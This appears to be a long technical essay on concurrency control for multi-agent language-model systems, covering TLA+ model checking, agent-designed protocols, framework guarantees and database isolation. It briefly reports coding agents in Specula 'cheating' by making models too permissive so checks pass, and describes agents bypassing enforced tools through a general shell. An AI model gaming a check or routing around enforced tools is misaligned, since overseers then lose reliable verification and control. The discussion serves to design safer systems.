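AWS engineers have used TLA+ since 2011 and, according to the 2015 article, had applied it to ten large systems. An engineer had already tested DynamoDB's code with simulated network faults, run long stress tests and written informal proofs. The model checker TLC then found a bug that could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recoveries interleaved with other work. Reviews and tests had missed the bug, which took at least 35 steps to trigger.

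In another case, a bug surfaced only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and describing the algorithm in it, and the checker then found the bug in seconds. The team had already reviewed a fix, but the checker showed that the bug could still occur through a different sequence of steps, so they wrote a second fix, which passed the check.

The 2015 article reports that engineers needed two to three weeks to get useful results from TLA+. Brooker and Desai later wrote in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many engineers had struggled with its mathematical style. For that reason, AWS has also been developing P since 2019, a language in which engineers describe a system as state machines that send each other messages. The team for S3, AWS's storage service, used P when it changed the service so that a read always returns the latest completed write, and found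 several design faults early.

These are AWS's own accounts, and they concentrate on successes and don't show how often a checked design later failed. Checking one part of a system also doesn't protect the rest. The 2025 outage began in DynamoDB's DNS automation, not in the replication protocol that TLC had checked.

### Checking protocols that agents design

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) applied TLC to coordination among language models. In their system, Claude Opus 4.6 reads a task description and writes a protocol for the agents that will carry out the task. The protocol specifies when each agent takes a lock, sends a message or waits for one. Where an agent has to make a decision, such as whether to approve a draft or send it back, the protocol lists both options and TLC tries both. If TLC finds a fault, Claude receives the counterexample and revises the protocol.

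The 48 test tasks involved three to seven agents. Claude's first protocol passed in 30 of them, and the protocols for the other 18 passed after one to four repairs. The number of states ranged from 30 to 7.7 million, but every final check took less than a minute.

Most of the faults were deadlocks. In one common pattern, a coordinating agent expects a fixed number of messages and stops after receiving them. If a worker's tool call fails and the worker sends its message again, no agent is left to receive the extra one. All nine tasks that used only locks passed on the first attempt, including one with seven dining philosophers, for which Claude gave the forks a fixed order. In the earlier benchmark, several models deadlocked often when they had to choose forks as they went. That benchmark tested different models, but the contrast suggests that a language model may be better at writing a rule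 in advance than at improvising one.

Xia and colleagues then had agents running GPT-5 mini carry out the tasks in simulation, with 432 runs under each of these conditions:

| How the agents coordinated | All goals met | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol in the prompt, monitor rejects undeclared operations | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Protocol in the prompt only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| Mediator carries out all locking and messaging | 44.7% | 4.5% |
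| Chat room, no protocol | 29.3% | 32.6% |

TLC had found no deadlock in any of these protocols, but agents still got stuck in 8.8% of monitored runs. The monitor restricts an agent to the locks and messages the protocol declares, but it doesn't enforce the order in which the agent uses them. An agent can therefore take two locks in the wrong order and cause a deadlock that TLC had ruled out. The mediator was stricter and had fewer deadlocks, but it couldn't adapt when an ordinary tool call failed, so many tasks remained unfinished.

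To measure the effect of checking alone, the researchers compared protocols that had passed TLC with versions that had not, using the same monitor for both. Across 15 tasks and 270 runs, the rate of deadlocks and livelocks was 14.1% for the protocols that had passed and 31.1% for those that had not. Checking helped a great deal even though the agents didn't always follow the protocol. Xia and colleagues did not check liveness, because some valid protocols contain loops that may never end, such as when a reviewer keeps rejecting a draft.

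Other tools check simpler properties or avoid the search. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that extracts workflow graphs from LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's Agent Development Kit. It can check, for example, whether an agent can reach a destructive tool without human review. It takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, but doesn't check whether a language model's output is true. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a method in which a developer describes the whole exchange of messages and software derives each agent's part from it in a way that rules out deadlock. The paper leaves model calls that never return, or that return outdated results, for future work.

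### From the model to the code

The 2015 article reports that engineers usually ask how they can know that the code matches the checked design, and answers "we do not know". AWS has since built PObserve, which uses logs from a running system to check whether the P model allows what happened. Agent frameworks could do the same, since they already log tool calls. But this detects mismatches only after they occur in a logged run.

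*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) has coding agents write the TLA+ model from existing code. The agents add logging to the program, run it, and check that the model allows every recorded run. If it doesn't, they repair the model. The agents sometimes cheat by making the model too permissive. For example, a model of Raft that lets a server vote for any candidate will allow every recorded election, but it will also allow elections that the real code would refuse. Specula therefore also checks the repaired model against the protocol's safety rules, which an overly permissive model will often break.

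When the checker finds a violation, an agent tries to reproduce it in the real program by inserting delays at the right points. Specula has found 249 bugs in 48 distributed and concurrent systems, 200 of them through model checking. The researchers reported 89 to the developers, who have confirmed 68. One was a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler since 2021. A full run takes about 1.5 to 10 hours, whereas the same group had earlier needed months to write such models by hand. Specula doesn't prove that the code is correct, but it makes model checking practical for projects that previously lacked the resources for it, which may include agent frameworks.

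Khan used Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust code, to prove that three small programs that manage agents' access to shared memory follow their abstract protocols. The proofs still rely on the correctness of Rust's standard lock and on two basic assumptions. The link between code and protocol is stronger than in S-Bus, but it covers much less software.

### What the search leaves out

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten agents with ten steps each have 11¹⁰ combinations of positions, or about 26 billion, before the model includes any data. *Token Coherence* (2026), which adapts a method for keeping processors' caches up to date, checked a model of three agents sharing one document, which had about 2,400 states. Its author expects the result to hold for ten agents but has not verified it.

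Checking small models still reveals many faults. Four of the five anomalies in Khan's catalogue appear with two agents and at most four operations, and the median counterexample in Specula had nine steps. But some faults take more steps to reach, such as DynamoDB's 35-step bug. Making a model smaller can also remove behaviour that matters. When TLC ran out of time on some of the hardest tasks in *TraceFix*, simplifying the protocol's retries allowed the check to finish, but the result then covered less of what the task required.

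A model also includes only the faults its designer thought of. Some failures don't break any rule about which states the system may enter. Brooker and Desai describe systems in which a brief overload makes clients time out and retry, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the original cause is gone. Every request may be handled correctly, but almost none finish in time. AWS studies this behaviour with simulations that estimate load and delay. Agents that retry rejected writes could cause a similar overload, and each retry would use more tokens.

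With agents, the most serious omission is probably a tool that bypasses the protocol. "Any permitted action" means any action in the model. If a real agent can also change the counter from the command line, the model needs another action:

```
Bypass(a): at any time
             counter := any value
```

This action leaves the version number unchanged, so another agent's version check will pass and its write will erase the change. The checker would find this error immediately, but only if somebody had added the action to the model. More generally, the guarantees in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) hold for every agent, even a hostile one, provided that the model covers every effect the agent's access makes possible. A developer can meet this condition either by restricting the agent's access or by adding the missing effects to the model and designing a protocol that tolerates them.

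A model checker tests only the rules it is given. In the canary deployment, it would have found no error if its only rule had been that every write must succeed. S-Bus satisfies its rule about versions, but texts that several agents wrote together still contained contradictions because no rule covered their meaning.

Copying rules from a textbook doesn't always work either. Raft counts an entry as committed only after a majority of servers have it in permanent storage. MongoDB, a database that uses a similar protocol, can be set to report an entry as committed once a majority have it in memory, which is faster. Specula's agents inferred this weaker rule from the history of the code. With the textbook rule, the checker would have reported a deliberate design choice as a bug.

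### Simulation testing

Deterministic simulation complements model checking because it runs the real code. Brooker and Desai describe how AWS runs a whole distributed system in a single thread, inside a simulator that controls the order of events, the timing and the delivery of messages. Engineers can test an order that caused trouble before, or let the simulator try many at random. If a test fails, they can repeat the run exactly.

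A developer could test an agent framework in this way without calling a language model. The simulator would replace each agent with recorded or random tool calls and vary the order in which they take effect. Each run would skip the minutes an agent spends reasoning and execute only the framework's own code, so the developer could try thousands of interleavings. This would catch a misplaced version check in the code, which a proof about the protocol would miss. But it covers only the orders the simulator tries, and random tool calls may never produce the sequence a real agent would choose.

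## What agent frameworks guarantee and what they need

The official documentation of current agent frameworks contains few guarantees about agents that write at the same time, so developers have little to test a framework's code against. Most of these guarantees cover records the framework keeps for itself, such as conversation histories and task lists. Files, databases and live services, which agents change through tools, usually have only the protection their own software provides.

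### State inside the framework

A LangGraph workflow consists of steps called nodes, which read a shared set of named values and return changes to it. According to LangChain's *INVALID_CONCURRENT_GRAPH_UPDATE*, LangGraph raises an error when two nodes running in parallel return a value for the same name, unless the developer has supplied a reducer, a function that combines the values.

The reducer has to suit what the nodes return. In the refund example, suppose the stored balance is 100, one node returns +50, another returns −20, and the reducer adds both to the balance. The result is 130. If the nodes instead return the new balances they calculated, 150 and 80, the same reducer gives 330. A reducer that kept only the last value would lose one of the updates without raising an error.

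The error also covers only writes in the same step. If one node reads a value in the first step, a second node changes it in the next, and a third overwrites it in a later step using the first node's reading, LangGraph raises no error.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, can store a conversation's history on OpenAI's servers or in the developer's own storage. If the history is on OpenAI's servers, only one process at a time can work on the conversation. A second process gets the error "Another process is currently operating on this conversation", which is quoted in the forum post *Conversation_locked error in Responses API*. According to the February 2026 version of OpenAI's *Running agents*, the SDK then waits and resends the same input. The processes therefore take turns, but the SDK doesn't check whether the second one's input still makes sense after the first one's changes.

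OpenAI's *Sessions* shows a support agent and a billing agent sharing one history in the developer's own store, but it gives no rule for what happens if both agents add to that history at once.

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) also keeps named values for each session. Google's *State* describes updates as thread-safe if they go through ADK's function for adding an event, and warns that changing a retrieved session directly can lose data. Thread safety keeps simultaneous updates from corrupting the store, but an agent can still overwrite a value with one based on an outdated read. *Developer’s guide to multi-agent patterns in ADK* therefore advises that each parallel agent write under a different name.

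Google's documentation is inconsistent about what parallel agents share. The developer's guide describes their session state as shared, while *Parallel template workflow agent* describes no automatic sharing between them and recommends locks if a developer gives them a common data object. It is safer to assume that they share state. Agents working for different customers can also conflict, because all users' sessions share any value whose name starts with `app:`.

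At least one release of ADK also had a version check. *fix* (andreikravchenko-oviva, 2026), a proposed code change, quotes the error that appears when a stored session has changed since the program loaded it. On MySQL, this error blocked the first event of every new session even though nobody else had changed anything, because ADK kept a time with a time zone and MySQL stored it without one.

In Claude Code's experimental agent teams, teammates share a task list. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task, and no teammate can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which blocks the tasks that depend on it. Claude Code reports a message as sent only once it is in the recipient's mailbox, but the recipient may still act before reading it.

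### Files, outside systems and protocols

The lock on Claude Code's task list does not protect the code files. Anthropic warns that two teammates editing the same file will overwrite each other's work, and advises giving each teammate its own files. A teammate can write a plan before it starts, but Claude Code approves the plan automatically, so this step won't catch an overlap.

OpenAI gives a similar warning for its Agents API, a hosted service for running agents. A main agent and its subagents share one file system, and agents that edit the same files are responsible for coordinating their changes. By default, up to six subagents can run at once.

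LangGraph's reducers also protect only the workflow's own state, according to a reply in the forum discussion *Are people hitting race conditions in multi-agent LangChain setups?* that appears to come from LangGraph's developers. An agent that changes an outside database has to rely on that database's transactions. For files, the reply suggests accepting a write only if the agent has read the file since it was last edited.

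The two main protocols for connecting agents, MCP and A2A, do not cover shared state. A2A lets one agent delegate work to another, including one at a different organisation. Cockroach Labs' *A2A Is Now an Open Standard. The Data Layer Underneath It Isn't* (2026) points out that A2A defines how agents send tasks and return results, but not what happens when two of them change the same record. If the agents belong to different organisations, they may use databases with different guarantees, and A2A has no transaction that covers both. Cockroach Labs sells a database, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

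| System | Protected | Not protected | Who must protect the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Values that parallel nodes write in the same step | Outside systems, and values read in earlier steps | The developer and the outside system |
| Claude Code agent teams | Claims on tasks | Files | Whoever divides the work |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Conversations on OpenAI's servers | Outside systems; no stated rule for local histories | The developer and the outside system |
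| Google ADK | Session updates through ADK's own function | Agents that write under the same name, and outside systems | The developer, with separate names or locks |
| MCP and A2A | No shared state | All shared state | The tool or database behind the protocol |

### Building concurrency control into the framework

Yang and colleagues want frameworks to detect conflicts themselves and to offer stated isolation levels. The best argument for this is that a framework can track what an agent does in every system it uses. A database has no record of the files an agent reads or the messages it receives, but the framework carries out the agent's tool calls and can log them all.

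A framework can also tell the agent why its transaction was aborted, for example that its write to `utils.py` conflicted with another agent's change to the function `parse_config`, instead of returning only "transaction aborted, please retry". Yang and colleagues add that a model needs far more skill to manage locks itself than to work under software that enforces them, which fits Cursor's experience.

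This approach fails when a write comes from outside the framework. Suppose an agent reads a balance of 100, and a clerk then changes it on the company's web page. The framework has no record of the clerk's write, so its check passes and the agent overwrites the change. An agent running on another company's framework could cause the same problem.

### Dividing the work

If agents never need the same resources, nobody has to detect or repair conflicts. Suppose each pair of agents has a 1% chance of a conflict during a job. Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one conflict is 1 − 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 85%. If dividing the work better cuts the chance for each pair to 0.1%, the chance of at least one conflict falls to about 17%.

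OpenAI's *Multi-agent* advises using a single agent when several would compete for the same resource. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes agents that maintain a codebase together, each with its own clear task. Anthropic suggests starting a Claude Code team with three to five members and notes that three focused teammates often do better than five scattered ones.

A division of work that made sense at first can fail when an agent discovers a new dependency. Suppose one agent owns the billing code and another owns the reports, and the billing agent finds that it has to change a date function that both use. The change may break the reports, but the billing agent can't finish without it. Some work can't be divided at all, such as a refund and a fee for one customer, which have to reach the same account. The canary deployment also went wrong even though the agents changed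 different objects.

### Leaving it to databases and version control

A check inside the database applies to every writer, including the clerk using the web page. Cockroach Labs argues that such checks matter more with agents, because agents compose queries as they work and nobody can review each one in advance.

In one example, two agents check whether anyone has claimed a task, both find it free, and both claim it. Under read committed isolation, both claims succeed and the second silently overwrites the first. Under serializable isolation, the database aborts the second transaction. The second agent then reads the task again and finds it taken.

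But each agent in this example keeps one transaction open from its check to its claim. An agent that checks and claims in separate tool calls normally loses this protection. If it instead keeps the transaction open while it reasons, the transaction may last minutes.

A conditional write avoids this. The command "claim this task if it is still free" works even if the agent read the task ten minutes earlier. Cockroach Labs objects that this relies on every developer to foresee the race. That is fair when agents write their own queries, but a developer can put the condition into a single `claim_task` tool and give agents no other way to claim a task.

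Retries can also overwrite newer data. Cockroach Labs advises agents' developers to rerun an aborted transaction's statements. If software automatically repeats "set the balance to 80", using the number the agent calculated before the abort, the second attempt will succeed and erase the refund. An ordinary program would recalculate the balance during the retry, but here the model did the calculation, so the framework has to return the conflict to the agent. Yang and colleagues argue more broadly that agents are too unpredictable, and their reasoning too expensive, for database methods to work unchanged.

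### Trusting capable models

A model can judge whether a change matters, which a version check cannot do. It may also detect that two paragraphs contradict each other, even if nobody wrote a rule to catch the contradiction. CoAgent showed that this judgement can save a lot of time, and the judgement should get better as models improve.

However, a model can't use information it doesn't have. Suppose two agents check the same invoice at the same moment, both find it unpaid, and both pay it. A much more capable model would do the same, because neither agent could see the other's payment before making its own.

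Yang and colleagues also object that negotiation between agents uses up tokens, and that no data exists for training agents to handle concurrency. The lack of data may be temporary, since a developer could generate it by running agents on conflicting tasks, but training would not have helped with the invoice.

Since the four approaches fail in different cases, a system can combine them. Dividing the work makes conflicts rare, and the system that holds the data makes the final check. The framework tracks which versions each agent has read and notifies the agent when a write fails. The model then decides how to revise its work.

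### Agents with a general shell

Suppose a framework gives agents an `edit_file` tool that rejects writes based on outdated reads. If the agents also have a general shell, one of them can change the same file with a command such as `sed -i`. The framework doesn't check that write or update the file's version number, so the next agent's check may pass when it should fail. This can also happen by accident, when an agent runs a code formatter or build script that rewrites files.

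This limits the tools that developers are now building. One participant in the LangChain forum discussion was developing Klock, which coordinates agents before they write. The participant reported that in a test with five Claude Code agents in one repository, about 24% of the intended changes disappeared while the build still passed. This is a single report from someone with a product to promote, but the participant also acknowledged that Klock protects only agents that call its library or its wrapped tools, and does not yet enforce anything at the file-system level.

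A prompt that tells agents to use `edit_file` is even weaker. A check is reliable only if agents have no other way to make the change. If agents can read the payment provider's password from the shell, they can pay an invoice without using the payment tool. If only a separate payment service has the password, every payment has to go through that service.

Database permissions work the same way. Cockroach Labs recommends giving agents a database account that can add entries to an audit log but can't change or delete them. The log then stays append-only even if an agent writes a faulty query or the application has a bug. A developer could also revoke agents' permission to update the accounts table and let them change balances only through a stored procedure, a small program inside the database.

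Agents can still have an unrestricted shell in a private copy of a repository, where they can damage only their own work. They then need permission to propose a merge but not to change the main branch. A live system has no private copy, so the restriction has to apply to the agents' credentials.

### Matching the guarantee to the work

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, propose choosing how to isolate agents based on how they work together. Agents with independent tasks get exclusive resources, agents building one product get branches that they merge regularly, and agents trying rival solutions get separate environments, from which the system keeps the best result. Their data-analysis agent scored 10.6% higher than the best existing agents, but it also had new methods for validation and memory, so the result doesn't show how much isolation helped.

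The right guarantee also depends on what the agents are changing and how much harm a mistake would do. For five common kinds of work, these are probably the weakest guarantees that suffice:

| Work | Weakest sufficient guarantee |
|---|---|
| Append-only notes | Each addition takes effect whole and exactly once |
| Shared repository | Private copies, and a merge only if the main branch is still the one the tests used |
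| Customer balances | The check and the change happen in one operation, once per request |
| Live cluster | Each change succeeds only if everything the agent relied on is still current |
| Outbound payments | One payment per debt, and only while the conditions for it hold |

**Append-only notes** don't need locks or version checks, because adding a note doesn't change the existing ones. The store only has to keep every addition and avoid duplicating it after a retry. *Tutorial*, from the database company Aerospike, demonstrates this with 64 writers adding to one session at once. This guarantee is too weak if agents also edit old notes. According to the forum discussion, a search may then return one passage from the old version of a document and another from the new. Giving every passage a version number would reveal the mismatch.

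**A shared repository** can work without full serializability because tests can find many of the faults that a merge misses, and developers can undo a bad merge before release. But the test results no longer apply if another merge reaches the main branch after the tests run. The server should therefore accept a merge only if the main branch hasn't changed since then, and otherwise rerun the tests on the combined code. If the tests are poor, the system should also check whether the files each agent read have changed since the agent read them.

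**Customer balances** need a stronger guarantee because a lost update costs somebody money and no test will reveal it. A single conditional command is often enough:

```
UPDATE accounts SET balance = balance - 80
WHERE id = 7 AND balance >= 80
```

If two agents each try to deduct 80 from a balance of 100, using a command that checks the balance first, one deduction leaves 20 and the other changes nothing. This holds even under read committed isolation, because the second command waits for the first and then checks the new balance. An idempotency key, stored in the same transaction, keeps a retry from deducting the money twice. If the rule covers several accounts, such as a limit on a family's total spending, the transaction needs serializable isolation. If an agent's decision also depended on other records, the transaction has to check their versions too.

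**A live cluster** must check the agent's whole read set, including any lists it searched. Snapshot isolation would have let the canary deployment through, and holding a lock while an agent reasons could delay an urgent repair. Checking the read set at the moment of each change avoids both problems. Since users see every change immediately, each one must also leave the cluster in a working state. Notifications like CoAgent's can save an agent from starting again, but the cluster should still make the final check because an agent may misjudge a notification.

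**Outbound payments** can go out in any order unless they draw on the same budget, but none should go out twice or after a manager has withdrawn approval. The software should hold each payment until it has confirmed every condition, as Atomix does with irreversible actions, and should keep those conditions from changing until the payment is final. It should use an idempotency key based on the debt, not on the agent. If the provider doesn't accept keys and a request times out, a person should find out what happened before anyone tries again, because a late payment is usually easier to fix than a duplicate.
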